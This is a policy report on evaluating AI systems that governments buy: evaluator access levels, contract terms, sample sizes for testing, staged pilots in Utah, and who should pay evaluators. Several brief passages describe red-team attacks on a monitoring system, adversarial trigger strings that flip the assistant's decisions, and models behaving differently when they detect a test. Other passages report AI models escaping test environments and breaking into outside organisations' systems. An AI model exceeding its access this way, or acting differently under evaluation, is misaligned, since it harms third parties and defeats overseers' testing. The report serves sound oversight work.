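Under the American rules, an agency that cannot get a vendor's code, model or data can test the system by querying it. Querying reveals many faults but not all of them, so a buyer has to decide which faults matter most before signing a contract that limits what an evaluator can see.

Suppose a city is buying an assistant for its benefits office. The assistant reads applicants' payslips and letters, works out their monthly income and recommends a decision to a caseworker. The vendor built it on a large language model that another company, the developer, owns and runs on its own servers.

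### What each level of access can reveal

An evaluator who can only query the system (black-box access) can submit made-up applications and examine the recommendations. This might reveal that the assistant treats a fortnightly wage as a monthly one, an error the vendor's brochure would not show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit, because they give evidence about the actual system and work with any kind of AI.

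But applicants can send an endless variety of letters, so the evaluator has to guess which ones will cause trouble. The answers also don't show why the assistant failed. Suppose an applicant encloses a letter describing domestic violence, a safety filter blocks it, and the assistant recommends refusal for lack of evidence. To an evaluator who sees only the recommendation, it looks as if the model read the letter and gave it no weight. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that evaluators who can only query a system cannot study its filters separately from the rest of it.

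An evaluator who also has the logs and settings would find the blocked letter. The logs record what the system did with each case, and the settings include the vendor's instructions, filters and connected tools. Some developers can also supply the probability the model gave each possible answer. If the model gave "refuse" 52% and "approve" 48%, submitting the same application again could easily produce the opposite recommendation. Without the probabilities, the evaluator would have to submit the case many times to discover this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes such probabilities and limited views of a model's internal signals as grey-box access.

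White-box access lets an evaluator see the model's weights and everything the model computes while producing an answer. It can expose triggers that nobody would think to try. For example, a fraudster might add a line of apparently meaningless characters to a letter to make the assistant recommend approval. An evaluator with white-box access can search for such a line by calculating how small changes to the text would shift the answer. However, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the older models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with open-source models first. The city's evaluator can therefore try known attacks of this kind using only queries. Few cities have the skills to use white-box access, and the city probably shouldn't pay for it.

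Access to documents and staff is separate from the levels of access to the model, because even the full weights don't show how a company chose its data or ran its own tests. The vendor's records might show that its accuracy figure excludes payslips the software could not read, or that the vendor tuned the assistant on decisions another city made under different income limits.

Staff may also know things that nobody has written down. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

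Writing about dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the deepest access may be suitable when a decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. For a benefits assistant, an evaluator would find far more of the likely faults in the logs, settings and vendor's test records than in the model's weights.

### Who holds the evidence

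Kalkar and colleagues divide the evidence into upstream information, which the developer holds, and downstream information about how organisations deploy and use the system. The city buys the system through a vendor, so the evaluator has to get evidence from the developer, the vendor and the city, and any of them can block access to it.

The developer holds the training data, the weights, its own safety tests and the record of which version is running. The city has no contract with the developer, and the vendor cannot provide information that the developer never gave it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some providers switch to weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without notifying evaluators. The city might test the assistant on a quiet Sunday and get a better model than its caseworkers get on Monday morning, and the vendor might not know either. The EU's AI Act makes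 developers of general-purpose models share some information with companies that build on them, but only the vendor receives it. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share it with evaluators of the finished system too.

The vendor holds the system's instructions and filters, and usually its logs. It can call them trade secrets, cap the number of queries or offer only a sales demonstration. Even the government's own data can be hard to get. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on its vendor to answer data requests about MiDAS, and failed to give state auditors complete and credible data on time.

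The city holds the case files and appeals, and its staff know how caseworkers use the recommendations. Its programme office could refuse to release files on privacy grounds, or choose which caseworkers the evaluator meets, much as the Phoenix executives did. The evidence often does not exist, because many organisations that use AI collect no information about what happens afterwards. If the city does not record how often caseworkers overrule the assistant, a contract with the vendor cannot secure that figure.

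An evaluator also needs to run the tests, or at least watch them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) covers 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by a network of government AI safety institutes. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show them running any models. In these cases, evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computers, money or model access never achieved more than partial independence. A city that writes test cases and lets the vendor run them has the same problem, since the vendor could rerun a failed case until it passed.

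### The limits developers set

Outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious faults, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat ones that broke.

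Developers also restrict what evaluators learn about a model. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but an evaluator cannot use it to judge the quality of the internal tests.

The most contested limit is now on what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning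 that relied on it.

Even so, the access was useful. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have found that disagreement harder to support.

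### How to settle disputes over access

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write a plan before testing begins. The plan covers the question, the system's version and intended use, the people it affects, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It also sets out where, how and for how long the evaluator will have access. The evaluator can change the plan later but must record the reason, and the final report must separate the planned tests from later exploration.

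The plan protects both the city and the vendor. If the city's plan lists 400 past applications, including 50 from people with two jobs, the vendor cannot argue after a bad result that those cases were never part of the test. The evaluator also cannot keep inventing stranger cases until one fails and then present that failure as typical.

A company that objects to a request for information would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbiter would make a final and binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar arrangement, under which large online platforms can respond to researchers' data requests by offering other data that would meet the same need. No such arbiter yet exists for AI evaluations, so the city's contract would have to name one. The contract should also set a short deadline, perhaps ten working days, because a vendor could otherwise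 win most disputes by letting them run past the launch date.

The third proposal is to make "insufficient evidence" a valid result. The report would list what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess because information was missing. At present, a vendor that withholds its logs may do better than one that hands them over, because the evaluator finds fewer faults. The new result removes this advantage only if the buyer doesn't count it as a pass, so the city's contract should say that a required test with insufficient evidence has not been passed. The arbiter matters here too, because an evaluator could otherwise fail a good product by asking for more information than it needed.

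### What embedded assessors have asked for

Some AI companies have started to embed evaluators, who usually work in the developer's offices and have access to its systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised such access in September 2026. The next month, six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish its results and lists independence among the conditions, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

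The main argument for embedding evaluators is that some failures happen long before a model is finished. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing is sound. When METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI, they still could not query the model involved.

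Charnock and colleagues recommend the following terms for embedded assessments:

- Assessors get the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer grants further requests unless it gives a specific reason to refuse.
- The developer can redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.
- Assessors have the final say over the text, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether any redactions affect their conclusions.
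- Payment does not depend on the result, and assessors disclose conflicts of interest.
- The developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but if the company used it, the public would learn only that an assessment had taken place.

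Developers are unlikely to let a city's evaluator work inside their companies. Embedded assessments also deal mainly with how developers control their own models, so they would provide little evidence about how well the assistant reads payslips. But the city can place an evaluator in its own benefits office for a few weeks to watch caseworkers try the assistant. The terms on redaction and editorial control would also work in an ordinary purchase. So would the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them. The city could ask the vendor to claim in writing that the assistant reads 99% of payslips correctly, then have the evaluator test that claim.

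### What vendors object to

Giving an evaluator access can expose trade secrets. An evaluator who sees a model's probabilities can sometimes work out its size and parts of its design, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this claim unsubstantiated. The claim has some merit for performance, which is much of what a city needs to know, but output tests do not show why a system failed or what the company left out of its own tests.

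Companies can protect most secrets without refusing access. Evaluators can analyse a model's internal states through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, and they can read code and documents in controlled rooms. In patent cases in northern California, for example, reviewers read the other side's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. Kalkar and colleagues also propose tiered reports, in which the city would learn how the model performs in its own office, without the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

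The security objection is stronger, but most of it does not apply here because the city's evaluator would test a released product with its normal safeguards on. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, during cybersecurity tests, reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the incidents occurred in third-party environments. The company therefore asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Other precautions include vetted staff, company-owned laptops, activity logs and accounts that expire. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems.

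Companies also worry that an evaluator's records could end up in court. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluation contract can require the evaluator to warn the company of such a demand and ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies must largely accept this risk, because an assessment that could never expose wrongdoing would give little assurance.

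In a small purchase, the most important objection to evaluator access is its cost. The vendor has to prepare documents, supervise visitors and answer questions, and testing may delay a launch. Standard contracts and a single contact person reduce the work enough for a large AI company, but a small vendor selling one cheap product could still spend more on a secured room and vetting than it earned from the contract. The city should therefore require only a few inexpensive forms of access.

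### A contract for the city

The city should put its terms in the solicitation, so that bidders include the cost in their prices and the city can see who refuses.

| Term | What it prevents | What a small buyer can probably get |
|---|---|---|
| A test copy identical to the live system, with the same model, instructions, filters and tools | The vendor passing the test with a better version than caseworkers will use | A test copy, with a signed list of any differences |
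| A fixed version from the start of testing until launch | A change that makes the results out of date before anyone has used them | A freeze on everything the vendor controls, and a named model version until the developer retires it |
| Notice of changes, with time to test them | An update introducing a fault that nobody is looking for | Advance notice of the vendor's changes, and prompt forwarding of the developer's notices |
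| Logs of each case, owned by the city | Nobody being able to explain a wrong decision or count how many there were | Full logs from the vendor's software, but not the developer's internal records |
| The right to publish findings | The vendor hiding a bad result from the public and other buyers | A public summary, after the vendor has had time to point out errors and secrets |
| Retesting at the vendor's cost after a failure | The vendor submitting unfinished work and leaving the city to pay for each new attempt | One or two paid retests, or a capped sum |

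The test copy needs realistic case files as well as the right software. Real files contain private information, so the city should remove names and account numbers, or run the copy somewhere only its own staff and the evaluator can reach. Clean, invented payslips are safer, but they would not reveal faults caused by bad photographs and handwritten corrections.

The vendor can promise a fixed version only for its own part of the system. The city can copy the GSA clause's wording on trying a new model while the old one is still available, in case the developer retires the model. The developer may also switch models without telling the vendor, so the city should rerun its own tests regularly, including at busy times.

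The logs should record what the applicant sent, what the model received, which version and settings were in use, whether a filter acted, what the assistant recommended and what the caseworker decided. The city should keep them at least until the appeal deadline passes. If the vendor refuses to supply logs, the city can record everything it sends and receives. It could then count wrong recommendations, but it could not tell whether a filter had removed a letter.

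Retests have to cover more than the case that failed. Suppose the evaluator finds that the assistant misreads fortnightly pay, and the vendor tells the model to treat any two payslips in a month as fortnightly wages from one job. The original case now passes, but the assistant makes mistakes about people with two jobs. Kalkar and colleagues recommend checking for such side effects after every correction. The vendor should pay for the retests but not choose who does them.

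A large vendor may offer a small city only its standard terms. Several cities buying together would have more influence, and they could share one evaluator and one set of test cases. A city negotiating alone should give up the paid retests before the test copy or the logs, because it can pay for another test later but cannot replace evidence that nobody kept. If the vendor refuses to provide either the test copy or the logs, the city should not use the product to recommend benefit decisions, though it might still use it to draft appointment letters.

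## How much can testing before adoption show?

Even with an identical test copy and complete logs, an evaluator can check only a sample of the decisions a system will make. A sample with no failures is good evidence against common failures, but much weaker evidence against rare ones than most buyers would expect.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a state agency makes two million benefit decisions a year and wants to be confident that its new AI assistant gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. The evaluator picks past cases at random, runs them through the assistant and has experienced caseworkers check every answer.

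If the assistant fails each case with probability p, it passes one case with probability 1 − p and n separate cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Evaluators usually want 95% confidence, which means that an assistant with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of passing every test. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995.

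| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures a year at that rate, in two million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 200 |

An assistant that passes 2,995 tests in a row could therefore still make as many as 2,000 wrong decisions a year. The true number may be far lower, but this test cannot show that. The agency should set a separate limit for each kind of failure before testing starts, because 2,000 clumsy letters might be tolerable but 2,000 families wrongly cut off would not be.

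The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the agency wants to rule out, not on how many decisions it makes. A city making 5,000 decisions a year needs the same 2,995 tests to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. It might sensibly stop at 299 tests, enough to rule out a rate of one in 100, accept that up to 50 decisions a year could be wrong, and spend the rest of its money on having caseworkers check every refusal.

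Requiring zero failures can reject good products. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 cases fails a tenth as often as the agency allows, but it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests. If the agency permits one failure, it needs about 4,740 tests, and the same assistant passes 92% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between these designs in advance. An evaluator who plans for no failures, finds one and only then extends the test to 4,740 cases raises the chance of passing a product that fails once in 1,000 cases from 5% to nearly 8%.

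### Why 3,000 tests can be worth 770

An assistant can treat one group badly even when its average failure rate is low. If people with two jobs are 10% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 cases includes about 300 of them, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% for that group but not 0.1%. To rule out 0.1%, the evaluator needs either about 30,000 random cases or a separate sample of 3,000 people with two jobs. The separate sample is much cheaper, but agencies can't afford one for every group, so they should choose groups where they have reason to expect trouble.

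Comparing two groups also takes large samples. The British government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, gives the example of a model that wrongly rejects 5% of the people it should accept in one group and 9% in another. An evaluator would need to test the model on about 640 such people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

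Evaluators often save time by writing test templates and varying the details. They might write 100 templates, including one about a nurse paid every fortnight, and produce 30 versions of each with different names, wages and employers. An assistant that mishandles fortnightly pay will probably fail many of the 30 nurse versions, so passing all 30 is much weaker evidence than passing 30 unrelated cases.

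Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the versions pass or fail independently and 1 if all 30 always share the same result. At a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator divides the 3,000 tests by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9, which gives the equivalent of about 770 independent tests. If the system passes them all, the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 0.4%. The state agency could then make up to 7,800 wrong decisions a year, instead of up to 2,000.

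Writing more versions hardly helps, because at this correlation 100 templates can never be worth more than 1,000 independent tests. The evaluator also has to guess the correlation or estimate it from earlier tests, because a run without failures contains no information about it. A report that gives the number of tests should therefore also give the number of templates.

### A result applies to one configuration and one set of users

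The calculation holds only if future cases resemble the test cases and the system stays the same. Suppose that after the assistant launches, a delivery company starts issuing a new kind of earnings statement, which soon appears in 5% of applications. If the assistant misreads a fifth of these statements, it gets 1% of all decisions wrong, ten times the limit it met in testing. The test contained no such statements, so the evaluator made no mistake in passing the assistant.

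Results for one task can also be a poor guide to another. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, first studied its system on urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99% of them, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), which helped convince the founders that it could renew prescriptions reliably. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the renewals programme, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A first or second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Nobody could have worked out these results from the urgent-care study, but the samples and measures differ, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the system got worse.

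*Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) suggests, as a research idea, that evaluators could reuse test material from similar AI systems. A small buyer could save a lot of work by reusing another agency's test cases. If it also reused the results, it would be assuming that the two systems fail in the same places, which is what it needs to find out.

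### Attackers, graders and leaked questions

Random tests measure how often a system fails by accident, but an attacker looks for one input that works and then uses it every time. If a meaningless line of text makes the assistant approve any claim, a test on 3,000 ordinary applications will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can put it in every application and sell it to others.

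Evaluators therefore need to run a separate attack test and report what the attackers achieved, how long they took and what access they had. An outside team found potential weaknesses in Doctronic under hostile use. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page adds that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that fixed blocks stop the system from dispensing controlled drugs. A fixed block is a good defence because it does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

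The next difficulty is marking the answers. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to work out the right decision, 3,000 cases take 1,000 hours, so an evaluator will be tempted to use another AI model as the grader. If that grader misses half of all failures, tests that would have shown a failure rate below one in 1,000 can only show that it is below one in 500. The grader may do worse if it is built on the same model as the assistant, because both may make the same mistake, such as treating fortnightly pay as monthly. Running more tests will not reveal an error that the grader always marks as correct.

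If caseworkers recheck 300 of the answers that the grader passed and find no mistakes, the hidden failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A better method is to mix 300 answers known to be wrong into the ones the grader checks. If the grader catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such errors, and the original limit on the assistant's failure rate barely changes. Caseworkers should take the wrong answers from the assistant's past errors, so that they resemble the mistakes it really makes.

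Test questions also become less useful with reuse. When the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question and can tune the product to them before the next round. If 600 of 3,000 cases have leaked, the other 2,400 can rule out only a rate of about one in 800 or higher, and the evaluator often won't know which 600 to discard. NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers. An agency that cannot do this with the assistant should hold some cases back and add new ones from recent applications. If the assistant does much better on the old cases than on the new ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test.

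A model may also behave differently under test. Statistical estimates from testing are reliable only if the system handles test cases as it would real ones, but recent models sometimes consider whether they are being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, a clean result may not hold in real use, and a larger sample will not correct for this.

An AI system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This is probably a small problem for software that only reads payslips, since a payslip looks much the same in a test as in real use. It matters more for an agent that can send letters or change records, because a made-up office with invented people is easier to recognise as a test. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by using real cases in the ordinary interface. After launch, they can compare the error rate in use with the rate in the test.

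### Running alongside staff, then starting small

In parallel running, the assistant processes live applications while caseworkers still make every decision without seeing its recommendations, so nobody loses benefits if the assistant is wrong. An agency that makes two million decisions a year handles about 8,000 each working day, so a month would provide roughly 160,000 real cases, including some from small groups.

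The agency cannot investigate every case, but it can check all those where the assistant and the caseworker disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. The sample matters because caseworkers also make mistakes, and a model trained on their past decisions may make the same ones.

Parallel running cannot show what caseworkers will do once they see the recommendations. Some may accept all of them on a busy afternoon. To find out, an agency needs a limited pilot, in which the assistant influences real decisions in a few offices. Phoenix's executives cancelled their pilot. Cases from one office are handled by staff with the same managers and habits, so their results are correlated, as they are for versions of one template. An agency will generally learn more from 200 cases in each of five offices than from 1,000 in one, especially if one of the five has an unusually difficult caseload.

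A staged release lets the system handle more people, with less supervision, as evidence builds up. This limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm, but only if officials are willing to stop between stages.

### What Utah's prescribing pilot can detect

In autumn 2026 Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health start prescribing acne treatment. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. Utah is acting as a regulator rather than a buyer, but an agency could release its own system in much the same way.

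ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the system prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this sample as weekly rather than monthly.

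The table shows the chance that a problem appears at least once within the first 100 and the first 500 patients, assuming one prescription per patient. Reviewers will miss some of the problems that appear, so the chance of detection is lower.

| How often the problem occurs | Chance of at least one case in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one case in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
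| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The early stages therefore usually catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the state can rule out a rate above about 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it can rule out a rate above about 0.6%, but a rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 serious reactions among 10,000 later patients.

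To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With 100 cases, the agreement test is fairly rough. A system that truly agrees with physicians 90% of the time has a 6% chance of passing, and one that agrees 93% of the time has a 29% chance. Nolla's own earlier figure was more than 96%, but a system at exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five.

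The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls for this agreement "across hundreds of cases". That would be a stronger test, but if some of the cases are repeat prescriptions for the same 100 patients, they are correlated and provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

Agreement of 95% also means something different in each stage. In the first, physicians can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, if agreement were exactly 95% across 400 patients, about 20 would receive a treatment that the reviewing physician would not have chosen, and they might use it for a week before anyone noticed. This is tolerable for a mild acne cream but would be much worse for a benefits system, because a family can miss a rent payment within a week.

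These numbers give small groups very little protection. If one patient in 50 has very dark skin, the first 500 patients include only ten. Even if the system works for all ten, its failure rate in this group could still be as high as about 26%. Earlier tests of camera systems found that products differed widely in how well they worked on darker skin. Nolla could recruit more of these patients or test its system on existing photographs.

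The safety exclusions need a different kind of test. The system must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Only a few such people may apply during the first stage, so a record of no missed exclusions could rest on two or three applications. Because the exclusions are written rules, an evaluator can check whether the system applies them by submitting thousands of made-up applications at little cost. Outside auditors and academic organisations stress-test the safeguards for the state. Even a system that applies the rules perfectly will miss a patient who does not know that she is pregnant.

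The third stage is the weakest at finding problems that patients don't report. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a certain mistake once in every 1,000. A 10% sample would catch that mistake once every ten months on average. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, so the sample would have about a 60% chance of catching the mistake at least once before the 12-month pilot ends. Side effects should be found sooner because physicians review every report, but a patient whose cream does not work may just stop using it.

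These stages are reasonable for low-risk acne treatment. The state also sensibly corrected Doctronic's programme, which could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, spread over 191 drugs. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250. Completing 250 prescriptions without a failure rules out a failure rate above about 1.2%, and the state can now apply that result to each group instead of only to the average.

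### When to test again

In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. A benefits agency needs a similar rule for wrong decisions, which are less obvious than a medical emergency.

The agency could have caseworkers recheck 300 random decisions every week and order a full retest whenever they find three or more failures. If the true failure rate stays at one in 1,000, the check would raise a false alarm about once in five years. If an update raises the rate to 1%, the check has a 58% chance of catching the change in the first week and an 82% chance within two weeks. The agency would make about 385 wrong decisions a week at that rate, so hundreds of people would receive one even if the check caught the problem in the first week.

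A smaller deterioration takes far longer to notice. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the alarm takes about 16 weeks on average to go off, by which time the agency has made more than 1,800 wrong decisions. The agency therefore needs other signals in addition to random checks, such as a jump in appeals, like the one in Michigan, or a jump in the number of recommendations that caseworkers reject.

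Some changes should lead to a retest even if no one has seen a failure. The British framework lists new data, a new model release and changes to the surrounding software. A benefits agency should add changes in the law and new groups of claimants. It will learn of many of the vendor's changes only if the contract requires the vendor to report them.

Retesting takes less work than the first test because the agency already knows the right answers. It can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 cases and ask caseworkers to examine only the answers that differ, perhaps 40. It should also include fresh cases, since the vendor may have seen the old ones. If the update was meant to improve how the assistant reads fortnightly payslips, most of the fresh cases should come from people who are paid some other way, because the vendor is least likely to have checked for side effects there.

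## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Whoever chooses and pays the people who run and repeat these tests can also replace them if they report bad results. Governments have five main options.

| Arrangement | Incentives | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme office hires a contractor | The contractor wants more work from the people who want the system delivered | Good, if the office knows whom to hire | Testing competes with development for the same budget |
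| Another office of the agency tests, or hires the contractor | Less schedule pressure, but both offices answer to the same leaders | Knows the agency's work, but may lack AI specialists | Low, if the agency moves an existing budget |
| A central government body tests | No stake in a single purchase, but exposed to politicians | Learns from many purchases, but may struggle to match private pay | Public money, shared across agencies |
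| The vendor hires an evaluator | The evaluator wants repeat business from vendors | The vendor can buy specialists and give them access quickly | No separate public bill, but the vendor can raise its price |
| A pooled fund pays and assigns | The evaluator gains little by pleasing the vendor or the programme office | Depends on having enough qualified evaluators | A levy, plus the cost of running the fund |

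### When the programme office hires

In 2011, 35 of the 41 major computer programmes at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that they had used IV&V or planned to. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Its Independent Acquisition Reviews* (2011) examined eight of them in detail and found that none had ensured its evaluator was fully independent.

One of the eight was a case-management system for immigration investigators. Its evaluator had to certify in writing that it was technically, managerially and financially independent, but the programme's manager supervised the evaluator. A larger programme, which was moving immigration applications from paper to computers, budgeted $62 million for IV&V but required only technical independence.

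Six of the programmes expected to spend a total of about $91 million on IV&V, and the other two gave no estimate. This spending ranged from 0.04% to 3.6% of a system's lifetime cost. Headquarters officials did not know how widely programmes were using IV&V, how much they spent in total or whether the results were satisfactory. DHS accepted GAO's recommendations, which included setting requirements for independence and collecting data on results.

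A California state department buying a records system for its veterans' homes hired one contractor both to carry out IV&V and to provide the project oversight that was supposed to show whether the IV&V was any good. According to the California State Auditor's *The State Paid Nearly $28 Million for a Flawed System* (2016), the contractor was not doing some important IV&V work and did not mention this in its oversight reports. The state's technology department relied on those reports and raised no significant concerns until the project had spent $15 million. The finished system did not reduce the homes' reliance on paper.

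Good managers can make this arrangement work better. In Hawaii, new managers of a tax computer project asked their IV&V consultant to be blunter and promised not to dictate or change its reports, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. But the next managers might not keep that promise. A firmer safeguard is a state law that requires Hawaii's chief information officer to send IV&V reports to the legislature within ten days, according to a covering letter to one such report by the consultancy Public Consulting Group. This costs almost nothing and gives managers less time to ask for a softer report.

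### Can a public body do better?

NASA gives its evaluators a budget that project managers do not control. An agency without a permanent IV&V programme can get some of the same protection by having another office manage the contract. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2009) found that the evaluator of a planned DHS finance system was not independent. By 2011, the chief information officer's staff managed the evaluator's contract and funding, although the system belonged to the chief financial officer. The evaluator could also take problems to the under secretary, who ranked above both officers.

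On paper, this was the best arrangement of the eight GAO examined. But DHS could not show that it was following its process for presenting the evaluator's findings to senior officials. In 2011, a DHS official said the department would cancel the system.

A central body is less involved in any single project, but it is closer to politicians. The California Department of Technology oversees other agencies' computer projects and can suspend or end them. The California State Auditor's *Weaknesses in Strategic Planning, Information Security, and Project Oversight* (2023) found that the department had identified serious problems but had not used its powers to get them fixed. The department had not suspended or ended a project since 2016. At the time of the audit, the state had 29 projects under way at an estimated cost of $3.7 billion. The department called its approach collaborative and disagreed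 with many of the auditor's conclusions.

The department belongs to the governor's administration, as do many of the agencies whose projects it oversees, and it also provides those agencies with computer services. Its director told Industry Insider California that it "guides over 150 state departments". Staff who have guided a project for years will find it hard to declare it a failure. The California State Auditor (2015) had already warned of a potential conflict in the department's oversight role. After the later audit, the auditor suggested an independent oversight board, with most members chosen independently of the governor (*Report 2022-114 Recommendation Responses*).

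A board like that would still need secure funding. DOT&E has more legal protection than most public evaluators, but the Defense Secretary still cut its staff by more than half. Hiring skilled staff is also a problem, because AI companies compete for the same people. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that licenses AI evaluators from political shifts and government salary caps. The same reasoning applies to a central body that runs the tests itself.

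### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help.

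The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

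The researchers randomly placed about half of the trial's 473 factories in the new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

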